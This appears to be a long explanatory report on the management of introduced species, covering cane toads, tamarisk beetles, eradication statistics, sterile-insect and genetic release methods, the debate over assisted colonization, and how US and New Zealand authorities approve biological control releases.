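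People also carry organisms past natural barriers and into places that others have cleared. Cane toads stow away on trucks and boats, and some travel thousands of kilometers ahead of the invasion front, according to *Don’t take a toad up the road*, from Western Australia's conservation department (DBCA). These toads may breed unnoticed and start a new front. In November 2026, people found single toads in Adelaide and in Tauranga, New Zealand, neither of which has an established population. *Cane toad’s removal a ‘huge relief’ for southern state* (The Queenslander, 2026) reports the removal of the Adelaide toad, and *Cane toad capture hailed biosecurity win* (SunLive, 2026) reports that a local tip-off led to the capture of the Tauranga toad. Removing such toads prevents new populations only if people notice every toad that could start one.

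Finally, other species adjust to the newcomer, so removing it can cause new harm, just as removing tamarisk can harm the flycatchers that nest in it. On Macquarie Island, between Tasmania and Antarctica, introduced cats were killing seabirds, and managers had removed them all by 2000. The cats had also been eating introduced rabbits, which then multiplied and stripped much of the island's vegetation. Biologists disagree about how much of the increase came from losing the cats and how much from the weakening of a virus that had kept the rabbits down. Australia later spent about A$25 million to remove the rabbits, rats and mice as well. People can come to depend on a successful control organism in a similar way. If California eliminated the vedalia beetle, the cottony cushion scale would probably return to its orange groves, as it did when insecticides killed the beetles.

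### What withdrawing a permit does

A government can stop issuing permits in a day, but this affects only what people do next. Wildlife Management Institute's *Saltcedar, Flycatcher and Saltcedar Leaf Beetle* (2010) explains that APHIS's 2010 ban on moving tamarisk beetles covered only transport between states, so states with established populations could keep using them within their borders. Six of the seven states in the flycatcher's range already had the beetle. Levi Jamison, who mapped the beetles for a conservation group, found that established populations were doing well on their own and breeding two or three times a season.

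Dan Bean, the beetle researcher, said that the ban arrived two weeks before the field season and set back many projects. Jamison said that fear of lawsuits had tied up money managers needed to monitor the beetles, just when the agency most needed to know where the beetles were going.

Permit rules still matter where people are the main way an organism spreads. APHIS's *Moving Tamarisk Leaf Beetles* asks landowners not to move the insects and warns of fines of up to $60,000 for a person who breaks the rules for profit and $300,000 for a company. Such penalties might have deterred the officials who took beetles to St George, but they can't stop beetles from flying there or toads from climbing into a truck.

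### What control of the cane toad has achieved

No one has removed the cane toad from mainland Australia, and control efforts now aim to reduce the harm and slow the spread. According to *Methods for invasive species control are transferable across invaded areas*, catching adults has little effect by itself, but combining it with methods that kill eggs and tadpoles may reduce numbers substantially. Western Australia's conservation department and its partners, including the region's Traditional Owners, have also spent 16 years teaching predators to avoid toads through conditioned taste aversion, in which an animal eats enough toad to become ill but not enough to die.

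The largest current project is a barrier to keep the toads out of the Pilbara. To get there, they must cross a dry strip between the Great Sandy Desert and the ocean, where the only water is in cattle troughs and dams. Replacing the open dams with concrete tanks and troughs that toads cannot climb into would leave the toads without water on the strip. Ready-made troughs can keep toads out and still be low enough for calves to drink from. Charles Darwin University's *Eradication would cost billions* reports a study led by Curtin University, which predicts that without action toads will invade the Pilbara by 2041 and could colonize three quarters of it, threatening 25 native species.

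Rio Tinto, a mining company, and its partners in an iron ore project have committed A$28 million over five years to help create this zone, which will cover 7,500 square kilometers, according to Rio Tinto's *Rhodes Ridge* page. Mining companies have an interest in the outcome because mines could face higher costs if the toads arrive, according to Curtin University's *New study reveals devastating impact of cane toads approaching the Pilbara*. BHP, another mining company, supported that research. The plan is promising because toads cannot survive for long without water, but nobody has yet held them back across an area this large. The barrier would also not stop toads accidentally carried past it or remove those already in the north.

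Gene editing is at an earlier stage. *Emerging trends in genome editing of wild animals* describes one experiment that disabled a gene cane toads need to activate their toxin, but the animals did not pass on the change. A second experiment produced the first inherited edit in cane toads, but it altered a pigment gene, which makes edited toads easy to recognize, and did not affect the toxin. Researchers would have to make the toxin edit heritable, then spread it through a very large wild population in which harmless toads might be more likely to be eaten.

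### What the eradication records show

The usual reference for weeds is plant ecologists Marcel Rejmánek and Michael Pitcairn's study of 53 infestations of 18 species in California. EPPO, the plant protection organization for Europe and the Mediterranean, summarizes the study's results by gross infestation area, which is the whole area people must search because the weed is scattered across it.

| Gross infestation area | Share eradicated |
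|---|---|
| Under 1 hectare | Almost all |
| 1 to 100 hectares | About 30% |
| 100 to 1,000 hectares | About 25% |

Rejmánek and Pitcairn thought success very unlikely above 1,000 hectares with realistic resources. *Successful Eradication of the Asian Longhorn Beetle, Anoplophora glabripennis, from North-Eastern Italy* cites the same study but gives a success rate of only about 50% for infestations between 0.1 and 1 hectare. The figures probably differ because EPPO's smallest class also includes sites below 0.1 hectares, which are the easiest to clear. The 53 infestations are spread over several classes, so each percentage is based on few cases, and the decline in success with area is more reliable than any single figure.

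Tobin, Kean and colleagues (2014), in *Determinants of successful arthropod eradication programs*, compiled 672 eradication programs against 130 species of insects and their relatives in 91 countries between 1890 and 2010. Success depended on the size of the infested area, how easy the species was to detect, the method of detection and what the species fed on. Tools aimed at a particular group of insects, such as scents that attract only certain moths, also seemed to help. A program's cost did not determine its outcome, but spending more may still help, because the most expensive programs were generally those against the largest infestations, which were the hardest to eliminate.

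The evidence that better detection tools make eradication more likely depends largely on two species, the gypsy moth and the Mediterranean fruit fly. *Eradicating the large white butterfly from New Zealand* reports that programs without sophisticated detection methods had lower success rates, but the effect was no longer statistically significant without these species. They account for 129 of the 672 programs (19%), and both are easy to trap with scent. New Zealand had no such lure for the butterfly, which threatened native relatives of the cabbage, and eliminated it by searching. *Sociality reduces the probability of eradication success of arthropod pests* (Howse, Haywood and Lester, 2023) found from 239 attempts that insects that live in colonies are harder to eradicate. One likely reason is that a colony can lose most of its workers and recover if a queen survives.

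Timing matters as well as area. *Which Factors Affect the Success or Failure of Eradication Campaigns* found that campaigns were likely to succeed only if they began within about four years of a species' arrival or detection. A lack of preparation also lowered the odds. The four years run from arrival in some cases and from detection in others, so the figure is only a rough guide to how quickly a government must act.

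Eradication has worked best on islands. *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication* reports 1,550 attempts to remove introduced vertebrates from 998 islands over more than a century, with a success rate of 88%. For mammals alone, *Globally important islands where eradicating invasive mammals will benefit highly threatened vertebrates* reports a success rate of 85% across more than 1,200 attempts. Rats, cats and goats are good targets because they cannot easily return across the sea, breed more slowly than insects, and can be poisoned, trapped or shot. These rates also reflect which islands people chose, since conservationists seldom pay for a campaign they expect to fail.

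Releasing a species on an island does not guarantee that it can be removed. The study that found the four-year threshold covered plants, invertebrates, fungi and other microorganisms. Unexpectedly, it also found that eradication campaigns succeeded less often on islands than on the mainland, once other factors were taken into account. A fungus with billions of spores can be as hard to remove from an island as from a continent.

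The cactus moth could be eliminated where the area was small and people were already watching for it. Mexico knew that the moth was spreading through Florida and had set traps along its own coast. The moth appeared on Isla Mujeres, off the Yucatán Peninsula, in 2006 and on nearby Isla Contoy in 2007. Each island covers only a few square kilometers. Mexican teams removed infested cacti and egg masses, set traps baited with the female's scent and released sterile moths. Mexico declared both islands free of the moth in 2009. By then, the moth had occupied hundreds of miles of coast in the United States for years, and the government there was trying to slow its advance.

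### Why area grows so quickly

A population that spreads at a steady speed in every direction occupies a circle whose area is π × (speed × time)², so doubling the time since release quadruples the area. The table applies this formula to three speeds. The first two are within the cane toad's range of speeds in its early decades, and the third is slightly below its later speed.

| Time since release | 1 km a year | 10 km a year | 50 km a year |
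|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 km² | 314 km² | 7,854 km² |
| 4 years | 50 km² | 5,027 km² | 125,664 km² |
| 10 years | 314 km² | 31,416 km² | 785,398 km² |

Rejmánek and Pitcairn saw little hope of eradicating weeds that had spread beyond 1,000 hectares, or 10 square kilometers. A species spreading outward from one point at 1 kilometer a year covers that area in about 21 months, and one spreading at 10 kilometers a year covers it in about nine weeks.

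Suppose a team can search 1 square kilometer a day, or 365 in a year. If the population spreads 10 kilometers a year in every direction, it occupies 314 square kilometers after one year. The team could search that area once during the second year, but in that time the population would spread over another 942 square kilometers. A team that waited a year would never catch up, even if it found every animal on the first pass.

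Across plant and mammal eradications, the cost per hectare has fallen by about 10% with each doubling of the area, so the total cost rises by about 80%. Doubling the delay quadruples the area and would therefore multiply the total cost by about 3.2.

Coasts and deserts keep real populations from spreading in neat circles, and many species spread slowly at first, which gives people more time. Hitchhikers leave less time, because each new colony starts its own circle and nobody knows where to look for it. The cane toad's spread also accelerated, so anyone who projected its 1940s speed forward would have underestimated the area at risk.

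### Releases designed to end

Some releases avoid the need for eradication because the organisms cannot found a lasting population. In the oldest method, workers rear huge numbers of insects of the pest species, sterilize them with radiation and release them. Wild females that mate with the sterile males lay eggs that do not hatch. The released insects die without descendants, so they disappear soon after the releases stop.

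Edward Knipling, the American entomologist who developed the sterile insect technique, showed with simple arithmetic why it works best when the pest is already scarce. Suppose one million wild flies multiply fivefold each generation, and a program releases nine million sterile flies each time. If the sterile flies compete equally for mates, 10% of matings are fertile in the first generation, so the wild population falls to 500,000 instead of rising to five million.

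| Generation | Wild flies | Sterile flies per wild fly | Fertile matings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 9 | 10% |
| 2 | 500,000 | 18 | 5.3% |
| 3 | 131,600 | 68 | 1.4% |
| 4 | 9,500 | 949 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 50 | 180,000 | Below 0.001% |

Human searchers find fewer animals as the population shrinks, but sterile males become more effective because they greatly outnumber the wild males competing for the last females. This amounts to a strong Allee effect, because the few remaining wild flies can hardly find fertile mates.

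The United States and its neighbors used this method to eliminate the screwworm, a fly whose larvae eat the flesh of living animals, from the southern United States to Panama. Because the fly still lived in South America, they had to keep releasing sterile flies in eastern Panama to stop it from spreading north. This barrier held for years but failed in the early 2020s, and by November 2024 the screwworm had reached Mexico again. A control organism such as the vedalia beetle would have kept working without further spending.

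Sterilization can also fail. In 1981, during a campaign against the Mediterranean fruit fly, California released supposedly sterile flies from a laboratory in Peru, but some were fertile. The safeguard depended on irradiating every batch properly and on inspections catching any failures.

Fish farmers use a different method to sterilize grass carp, an Asian species stocked in ponds to eat water weeds. Shortly after fertilization, they expose the eggs to heat, cold or high pressure, which makes each egg keep a set of chromosomes it would normally discard. The resulting fish is *triploid*, meaning it has three sets of chromosomes instead of two. Three sets cannot pair evenly when the fish makes eggs or sperm, so it is almost always sterile. The US Fish and Wildlife Service tests samples from batches of these fish before hatcheries ship them to states that require sterile stock.

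The sterile grass carp worked as designed, but they could not make up for the fertile ones that had already escaped or that some states continued to allow. In 2012 researchers identified young grass carp from Ohio's Sandusky River that had hatched in the wild, and in 2015 they collected fertilized eggs there. Sterile carp can also do harm, because a triploid may live for a decade or more and go on eating plants that the pond's owner wanted to keep.

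Genetic engineering offers a third way to limit a release. The British company Oxitec developed a strain of *Aedes aegypti*, the mosquito that carries dengue, with a gene that kills most offspring before adulthood unless they receive an antibiotic. Workers rear the mosquitoes with the antibiotic and release males, which do not bite. Most of their offspring in the wild die, so the gene should disappear soon after the releases stop. Oxitec tested the strain in the Brazilian city of Jacobina between 2013 and 2015.

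In 2019 the biologist Jeffrey Powell and colleagues reported that between 10% and 60% of the mosquitoes they sampled in Jacobina, depending on the sample and the criterion, carried some DNA from the released strain. A few percent of the offspring can survive without the antibiotic, and survivors had evidently bred with local mosquitoes. The lethal gene did not establish. The journal later published an expression of concern, partly because the paper included speculation, without evidence, that the mixing might make the mosquitoes hardier. The finding still shows that a release can leave other DNA in the local population even when the engineered gene disappears. The suppression was also temporary, and the local mosquitoes recovered to nearly their earlier numbers.

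An animal normally passes a given copy of a gene to half its offspring. A *gene drive* raises that share above half, so an edited gene can spread quickly through a population, according to *Evolving conservation*. A small release could in principle alter or suppress a species across its range, which makes the method attractive against widespread pests such as the cane toad. Such a release would also be hard to undo, because withdrawing approval would not remove the drive from wild animals.

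Biologists at Macquarie University in Sydney are trying a self-limiting way to control the cane toad. They have used gene editing to produce tadpoles that never turn into adults. Cane toad tadpoles eat the eggs of their own species, so edited tadpoles in a pond could destroy the next generation of wild toads and then die without breeding. If this works outdoors, it will carry little risk of a permanent mistake, but people will have to keep stocking a great many ponds across 1.2 million square kilometers.

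## Moving species to save them: the record and the dispute over assisted colonization

Conservationists who release an endangered species, unlike people who release sterile flies, want the population to last. They usually look for a place where the species used to live. When no such place is likely to stay habitable, some propose moving the species outside its historical range, which is called assisted colonization. Biologists have argued about the idea since around 2007.

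### The case for moving species

Because of climate change, the conditions that many species need are moving toward the poles and up mountainsides. Hoegh-Guldberg and colleagues (2008), in *Assisted colonization and rapid climate change*, described species that cannot follow. Farmland and towns block the path of some, mountain species eventually have no higher ground to move to, and some North African species would have to cross the Mediterranean. In the last two cases, they wrote, moving the species may be the only way to prevent its extinction.

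They accepted that past introductions had often gone badly, and proposed a series of questions to find the low-risk cases. Managers first ask how likely the species is to decline or die out as the climate changes. If the risk is low, they continue ordinary conservation. If it is moderate, they connect patches of habitat in the direction the species needs to travel, reduce other pressures on it, or bring in heat-adapted individuals from warmer parts of its range. Managers consider moving the species elsewhere only if the risk is high, and then ask whether people could establish it there and whether the benefits would outweigh the biological and social harms. Where a move is impossible or too expensive, people might build habitat, such as an artificial reef, and let the species arrive on its own. The last resort is to store seeds, eggs or sperm.

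Hoegh-Guldberg and colleagues also proposed moving species only within one broad biogeographic region, meaning an area whose parts share similar groups of organisms. The introductions of the cane toad to Australia and the Nile perch to Lake Victoria both crossed a boundary between such regions.

Later supporters put more weight on the harm of leaving species where they are. In *Intended Consequences*, a collection of papers sponsored by Revive & Restore, a group that promotes genetic methods in conservation, Ryan Phelan and colleagues argued that planners should consider the effects of failing to act as carefully as the unintended effects of acting. Another paper in the collection criticized conservationists for an "ethos of restraint" that makes caution the default even when a species is disappearing.

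### The case against

The decision sequence requires estimating how likely the species is to die out if it stays and how likely it is to harm other species if people move it. Ricciardi and Simberloff (2009) argued in *Assisted colonization is not a viable conservation strategy* that nobody could make either estimate, so comparing them would give a false sense of scientific certainty.

Their main reason was that a newcomer's effect depends on local conditions, so the same species can wipe out a native in one lake and live alongside it in the next. The best predictor of harm is what the species has done in other places where people introduced it, but most candidates for rescue have no such history. The history of a close relative is a poor substitute. The house sparrow overran most of North America after people released it there, while the tree sparrow, from the same genus, spread slowly and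 not very far. Being rare in its native range doesn't guarantee that a species will be harmless elsewhere either. The singida tilapia, a fish, is critically endangered in Lake Victoria and a pest in some African reservoirs.

Harm can also take decades to appear. In 1959 Californians stocked reservoirs with the wakasagi, a Japanese smelt, which seemed harmless for 35 years. Then it turned up in the Sacramento–San Joaquin estuary and began to interbreed with the endangered delta smelt.

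In two of their examples, wildlife managers tried to help an animal by adding to its food. In Newfoundland, they introduced the American red squirrel to feed the declining pine marten. The squirrels ate the black spruce cones that the Newfoundland red crossbill depended on, and the bird nearly died out. In Flathead Lake, Montana, managers released a freshwater shrimp to feed the lake's introduced kokanee salmon. The shrimp spent the day on the lake bottom, out of the salmon's reach, and competed with the salmon for food. The salmon population crashed, and then so did the population of eagles that ate them.

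Ricciardi and Simberloff called assisted colonization "ecological roulette" and said the precautionary principle should probably rule it out. They feared that taking it seriously would encourage well-meaning people to move species without permission and distract from protecting habitat. Fazey and Fischer (2009) agreed in *Assisted colonization is a techno-fix* that the attention might make policymakers too optimistic.

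Forecasts of extinction are uncertain, as are forecasts of harm. In the mid-1990s butterfly specialists expected the Quino checkerspot of southern California to die out as the climate warmed and its habitat shrank. Instead, it moved to higher ground and began laying its eggs on a different plant. Camille Parmesan, who co-wrote the 2008 proposal, said she had also expected it to disappear. But models suggest that most or all of the butterfly's present range in the United States will become uninhabitable, and that the best future habitat lies about 400 km to the north. Managers would have moved the butterfly too early if they had relied on the first forecast, but they may act too late if they now ignore the second.

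### Are short moves safer?

Supporters often argue that moves within a continent seldom cause invasions. Both sides cite a figure close to 15%, but the figures measure different things.

The biologists Mueller and Hellmann examined 468 documented invasions and found that 14.7% involved a species from the same continent, mostly fish and crustaceans. That share alone doesn't show whether moves within a continent are safer, because it also depends on how many species people moved within and between continents. If people had moved nine species between continents for every one they moved within a continent, moves within a continent would have made up 10% of the moves but 14.7% of the invasions, so they would have been more likely to cause an invasion.

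Ricciardi and Simberloff measured the risk per species, which managers need to know. They examined 204 successful introductions of 152 mammal species. Of the species introduced elsewhere on their own continent, at least 15% had reduced a native population. The rate was higher for mammals taken to other continents or remote islands, so supporters of assisted colonization are right that distance matters for mammals. The data include introductions made for any purpose, so careful rescues might do less harm.

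In California and the Great Lakes, introduced freshwater fish from the same continent and from overseas did not differ detectably in how likely they were to have severely reduced a native population. Lakes and river systems are isolated from one another much as islands are, so a fish from a neighboring basin can be as unfamiliar to native species as one from Asia.

### The American record

Ben Novak, Ryan Phelan and Michele Weber (2021) reviewed 125 years of US conservation translocations in *Intended Consequences*, covering 1,013 species and subspecies (The Wildlife Society gives 1,014). Only one had caused a loss of biodiversity. The other harmful releases they found were made for economic or cultural purposes, such as stocking lakes for anglers. Translocations had helped 14 of the 47 species and subspecies that had recovered enough to leave the endangered list.

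They also counted organisms released to control pests, since opponents of translocation often cite them. Of 3,014 released worldwide, they found that 42 (1.4%) had damaged whole ecosystems, all of them first released before the 1980s. The result depends heavily on the definition of damage. A count that included harm to populations of native plants would add the thistle weevil *Larinus carlinae*, released in 1990.

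Novak is the lead scientist of Revive & Restore, which hopes to bring back extinct species and has helped clone an endangered ferret. The group says the collection is meant to counter worries about unintended consequences. The count should still be judged by how the three compiled it, starting with its one harmful case.

### The watercress darter

The watercress darter is a small endangered fish that lives in a few springs around Birmingham, Alabama. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Watercress Darter (Etheostoma nuchale) 5-Year Review* (2022) records that in 1988 biologists moved fish from Roebuck Spring to three other springs to expand the species' range. The darters thrived in only one, Penny Springs, also known as Tapawingo Spring. According to a letter from the American Fisheries Society (2022), the Service released 200 fish there.

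Another darter already lived in that spring, and biologists took it for a more common species. In 1999 Bart and Taylor described it as a separate species, the rush darter. It occurs in only three Alabama counties, and the government listed it as endangered in 2011. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Rush darter (Etheostoma phytophilum) 5-Year Review* reports that nobody has collected it at Penny Springs since 2001.

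Kuhajda, a biologist who surveys these fish, told The Nature Conservancy's *Recovery* (2019) that the newcomers had outcompeted the rush darters and eliminated them from the spring. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service writes only that the two appear to be competing. The evidence is that the newcomers became more common as the rush darters vanished. In nearby Cunningham Creek, where both species live, biologists have seen no sign that either is displacing the other.

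The move also gave the watercress darter a reserve population, as the biologists wanted, though it probably caused the rush darter to lose a home. In 2008 the city of Birmingham removed a small dam at Roebuck Spring because it thought the water was too high around some tennis courts, and an estimated 11,760 watercress darters died. Penny Springs holds the only other confirmed population of the same genetic group as the Roebuck fish.

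No assessment in 1988 could have listed the rush darter as a species at risk, because nobody had recognized it as a separate species. The American Fisheries Society therefore recommends sequencing the DNA of species that a newcomer might affect. Unrecognized species can also lead people to undercount harm afterwards. If Bart and Taylor had not studied the fish, its disappearance would have looked like the loss of one local population of a common species, and the review might have reported no harmful cases.

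### What one recorded case can show

David Strayer, a freshwater ecologist, objected in the title of his *Comment* (2022) that the review overestimated the successes of translocations and minimized their risks. Novak, Phelan and Weber (2022) answered in *Response to Strayer (2022)* that he had not named a single conservation translocation that harmed an ecosystem. They added that even repeated failures to establish a species had not stopped people from trying again, as with the Miami blue butterfly.

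Their challenge to name a case is persuasive only if people have looked for harm. A release with no recorded side effects may have had none, or nobody may have checked. To show how much this matters, the table assumes that researchers found one harmful case among the species whose side effects they studied. It gives the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the highest true rate of harm that is plausible given one case.

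| Species studied for side effects | Observed rate of harm | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,013 | 0.1% | 0.55% |
| 100 | 1% | 5.4% |
| 50 | 2% | 10.6% |

The record is excellent if biologists studied the effects of every release, but if they studied only one species in 20, it is compatible with a rate of harm not far below the 15% for mammals. Biologists usually monitor a rescue to see whether the rescued species survives, so the number of species whose effects they studied is probably far below 1,013. Pearson and colleagues, whose review included the return of lost species, found more unintended outcomes where researchers had examined more kinds of interaction. The review by Novak and his colleagues also favored a good result in uncertain cases. According to The Wildlife Society, it counted releases with no clear side effects as positive if they restored a missing species.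 The return of tule elk to parts of California, for example, neither improved the diversity of native plants nor visibly harmed it.

The American Fisheries Society repeated the claim that only one US conservation translocation had caused harm, and then described another that went wrong. Managers brought an endangered Hawaiian tree of the genus *Hibiscadelphus* into Hawaii Volcanoes National Park, where another endangered species of the genus grew, to preserve them both. The two species crossed and produced vigorous hybrids. To protect the few remaining trees of the local species, managers had to remove the hybrids and the species they had brought in. No species was lost, so a count of lost biodiversity would leave this case out. The Newfoundland squirrels fall outside a review of the United States, but their introduction was meant to help a declining native animal and nearly destroyed another.

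Hybrids may also be less dangerous than critics assume. In the same collection as Novak's review, Hirashiki, Kareiva and Marvier checked 35 invasive species that an international database lists as possibly threatening native species by interbreeding with them. The database cited direct evidence of hybridization for only 16. For 18 of the 35, there was no evidence that the hybrids were more or less fit than their parents.

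### Success and safety

The largest statistical study of translocations, *Lessons from a century of conservation translocations* (Morris, Moseby and colleagues, 2021), is about whether the released animals survived. It covers 514 translocations of land vertebrates from around the world and records whether each one succeeded and how fast the population grew. The success rate rose through the twentieth century and seems to have leveled off at about 75% around 1990.

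*Lessons from a century of conservation translocations* reports that larger releases did better, but the gains diminished above 20 to 50 animals, and the number released per project has not increased over time. Populations founded by captive animals shrank on average, while those founded by wild animals grew. Projects that spread releases over a longer period did better. Success was less common in Oceania, perhaps because introduced predators and other invaders are hard to control there.

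None of these factors explained the rise in success. The cause may be something the researchers did not measure, or project teams may have become more willing to call their own work a success. Marino, McDonald and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the evaluation of animal translocations*, found that translocations commonly lack a standard definition of success, which leaves teams room to judge their own work generously. Early results can also mislead. *Identifying predictors of translocation success in rare plant species* (2023), which covers 275 plant translocations monitored for an average of 7.9 years, warns that the conditions that help plants establish may differ from those they need to persist.

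Translocations usually fail because the released population dies out. That is bad for the species but mostly harmless to the species already living there, apart from any disease it brought. Success and safety are therefore separate measures, and a successful release can do more harm than a failed one. Releases of the watercress darter failed in two springs and did no known damage there, while the only one that succeeded caused harm. If a quarter of all translocations fail, including those failures makes the whole group look safer but gives no evidence of what a thriving population would do.

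A few years of monitoring can also show that a population is growing, but ruling out harm takes much longer. The plant study followed its cases for about eight years on average, while the wakasagi and the cactus moth took more than three decades to cause problems.

### Why rescues have done less damage than pest control

Even with these doubts, conservation translocations have probably caused less harm per release than biological control, particularly the poorly tested releases before the 1960s. To suppress a pest, biologists look for an organism that multiplies quickly and reduces another species' numbers, and they may release thousands. A typical rescue involves a few dozen animals, and some rescued species breed slowly. A pair of California condors usually raises one chick every two years. When a small population grows slowly, people have time to notice a problem and can sometimes catch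 the animals again.

Most rescued species go back to places where they once lived. They have encountered the local prey, competitors and diseases before, and biologists may have records from that time. Even so, forecasts are imperfect. Before wolves returned to Yellowstone, the government published a detailed environmental impact statement. Doug Smith and Rolf Peterson, writing in *Intended Consequences*, checked 51 of its predicted outcomes and found that 78% had come true. Roughly one in five was wrong, even though wolves are among the best-studied predators in the world and had been gone from the park for only about 70 years.

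A species outside its historic range loses this advantage. It may still be rare and slow to breed, but rarity often results from hunting, disease or habitat loss, which may all be absent from its new range. The tilapia that struggles in Lake Victoria, for example, overruns reservoirs elsewhere. Some threatened mammals also thrive in countries where people introduced them. Lundgren and colleagues called such animals "assisted migrants", but in 2025 Mark Schwartz and Simberloff objected that the term confuses these introductions with deliberate rescues.

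The American review therefore provides much more evidence about returning species than about assisted colonization. Until 2023, US rules generally confined experimental releases of listed animals to their historic range, so the 1,013 can include few cases outside it. If there were 30, for example, one harmful case would be a rate of about 3%. Even the darter is hard to classify. One U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service document places Penny Springs within the species' range, though not at a historical site, while another says the fish were moved outside their native range.

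### Assisted colonization in practice

The best-documented official attempt involves the western swamp tortoise, a critically endangered species from a small area near Perth, Australia, where the wetlands are drying. In 2016 biologists released 24 captive-raised juveniles about 300 km farther south. Four years later they reported generally positive results, though there were too few animals for firm statistical conclusions. A second trial began in Scott National Park in 2022. Nicola Mitchell, who leads the work, has said that the team could undo a mistake by recapturing the tortoises, which is realistic for a slow animal that lives in a few wetlands.

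In 2024 American biologists and their partners released nine Guam kingfishers on Palmyra Atoll, thousands of miles from Guam. Brown tree snakes, which people had accidentally brought to Guam, had eliminated the birds there in the 1980s, and the species survived only in captivity. The birds were moved because the snakes are still on Guam and make it unsafe for them to return, not because of climate.

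Foresters have taken assisted colonization further, with less dispute. British Columbia has changed its rules so that companies replant logged land with seed suited to the expected climate, and has allowed planting of western larch about 1,000 km north of its usual range. Foresters were already used to choosing where seed should come from, and the trees they plant are common and commercially valuable.

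The most debated case is a private effort to save the Florida torreya, a tree that grows wild only in a small area on the border of Florida and Georgia. Disease and other pressures have killed most of the mature trees there. In 2004 the science writer Connie Barlow founded the Torreya Guardians, who argue that the last ice age pushed the species south and that its large seeds kept it from returning north when the ice retreated. Official conservation efforts had concentrated on growing cuttings in pots and protected plantings. Barlow thought this was pointless without a wild place for the trees to go, and compared a potted tree to a caged animal.

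The group needed no permit. US law restricts moving endangered animals much more tightly than moving endangered plants, and private citizens may give away nursery-grown plants as long as no money changes hands. In 2008 volunteers planted torreya seedlings on private land in the mountains of North Carolina. Others have since planted seeds or seedlings as far north as Wisconsin, Michigan and New Hampshire. The trees are doing well in North Carolina but are growing slowly in New Hampshire. By 2023 a grove in Cleveland, Ohio, was producing more than a thousand seeds a year.

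Schwartz, who had worked on the tree in Florida since 1988, opposed the plan from the start. He worried that the tree might become invasive, that the plantings might carry its diseases north, and that others would copy the method with riskier species. Simberloff objected that the volunteers acted without expert oversight. So far nobody has reported that the torreya is spreading aggressively, and a slow-growing, large-seeded tree is an unlikely invader. But the group has no officers, staff or systematic monitoring, so if a problem appeared, no one would be responsible for finding and removing every planting. The Utah officials who moved tamarisk beetles also wanted faster results than a formal program offered, and the beetles could spread far more quickly than the torreya.

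Federal policy has since moved toward the volunteers' view. Under section 10(j) of the Endangered Species Act, the government can release a listed species as an "experimental population", which it may manage under more flexible rules. The American Fisheries Society explains that officials could previously place such a population outside the species' historic range only if its main habitat had been irreversibly altered or destroyed. In June 2022 the Fish and Wildlife Service proposed removing this restriction. Revive & Restore's *What we think is extreme today may be common* reports that the proposal drew more than 500 comments, many of which repeated the old warnings about unintended consequences. The Service adopted the change in June 2023.

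The rule allows such releases without requiring them, and they remain uncommon. Schwartz has said that moving enough species to address the threat from climate change seems unworkable. Researchers are still working on the comparison of risks that Ricciardi and Simberloff thought impossible. In *Ecological Risk-Benefit Analysis for Assisted Colonization* (November 2025), D'Andrea, Barabás and colleagues described moving a species outside its range as one of the few options left for some species. Even a good method for weighing the risks will need evidence about what happens after such moves, and the tortoises and kingfishers were moved only a few years ago.

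## How releases are approved, staged and monitored

The Torreya Guardians needed no permit to plant an endangered tree far outside its range. A researcher who wants to release a foreign insect to control a weed in the United States needs years of test results and the consent of a federal agency and the receiving state. In New Zealand, a committee must decide on such a release within a fixed time.

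### Approval in the United States

The Plant Protection Act of 2000 lets the USDA regulate organisms that people release against plant pests and weeds, because those organisms might themselves damage plants. APHIS, the USDA's inspection service, issues the permits. APHIS's *Technical Advisory Group for Biological Control Agents of Weeds Manual* (2025) describes the steps for organisms used against weeds.

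An expert panel, the Technical Advisory Group, reviews each proposal first. It began in 1957 with members from five federal agencies, and APHIS now seeks a representative from each of 13, including the Fish and Wildlife Service and the Environmental Protection Agency. Canadian and Mexican officials also comment, because insects cross borders. Researchers send the panel their list of test plants early, sometimes before they have chosen an insect. Members can then add plants or point out that someone values the weed. After the tests, the researchers submit a petition, and each member recommends release, release with reservations, or no release.

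The panel's chair combines these replies into one recommendation without counting votes. The chair may recommend against a release that eight members favor and four oppose, and a single unresolved objection need not block a release. If a member organization misses the deadline without asking for more time, the chair assumes it does not object. The manual advises the panel to be conservative, because a released organism is hard to control.

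APHIS then makes its own decision. It usually agrees with the panel but does not have to. For example, USDA first refused the starthistle weevil even though the panel had recommended it.

If APHIS supports a petition, it checks the release against the Endangered Species Act. When it expects no effect on any protected species, it can go ahead without consulting anyone. When it expects some effect but probably no harm, it asks the Fish and Wildlife Service to agree in writing. When harm is likely, the law requires a longer formal consultation, but APHIS very rarely pursues one, and the petition usually ends there regardless of the insect's potential benefits.

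APHIS must also write an environmental assessment and give the public 30 days to comment. It then either finds that the release would have no significant impact or must prepare a much longer impact statement. Before publishing the assessment, it normally writes to Native American tribes in the areas the organism is likely to reach. If a tribe asks for consultation, APHIS pauses its preparations until the consultation ends. The receiving state must also approve the permit.

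Control organisms that eat insects go through a similar process, with advice from a Canadian review committee. According to slides from NAPPO, the North American Plant Protection Organization, APHIS does not usually need to consult the Fish and Wildlife Service about them. This may be partly because far fewer insects than plants have federal protection. As a result, these organisms often get a lighter check, even though it is harder to predict what they will attack.

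Undark reports that testing and permitting together take three to 15 years and cost $1 million to $2 million. Mark Wright, the Hawaiian entomologist, supports careful permitting but called the American version "a long, convoluted, crazy process". Other researchers complained of changing requirements and inconsistent decisions.

### Approval in New Zealand

In New Zealand, the Environmental Protection Authority (EPA) decides whether people may release a new organism. *Applications to release biocontrol agents* describes the process from the perspective of Landcare Research, an institute that applies for these approvals. Applicants must consult Māori groups before applying and must report the results. They also submit a risk assessment and a cost-benefit analysis.

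The EPA announces the application within 10 working days, and the public then has 30 working days to respond. EPA staff review the evidence for an independent committee. The committee may hold a public hearing, and then approves the release, declines it or asks for more information. The process must finish within 100 working days, unless the committee is waiting for information. Approved organisms stay in containment until the Ministry for Primary Industries has evidence that they are the right species and free of disease and unwanted organisms.

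The committee must first apply minimum standards that no benefit can override. It declines any organism that is likely to significantly harm native species in their natural habitat, the habitats themselves, the country's genetic diversity or, according to the Ministry for the Environment (2023), human health. It also declines parasites and disease-causing organisms unless people import them to act as parasites or cause disease. Without this exception, the country could never release a parasitic wasp.

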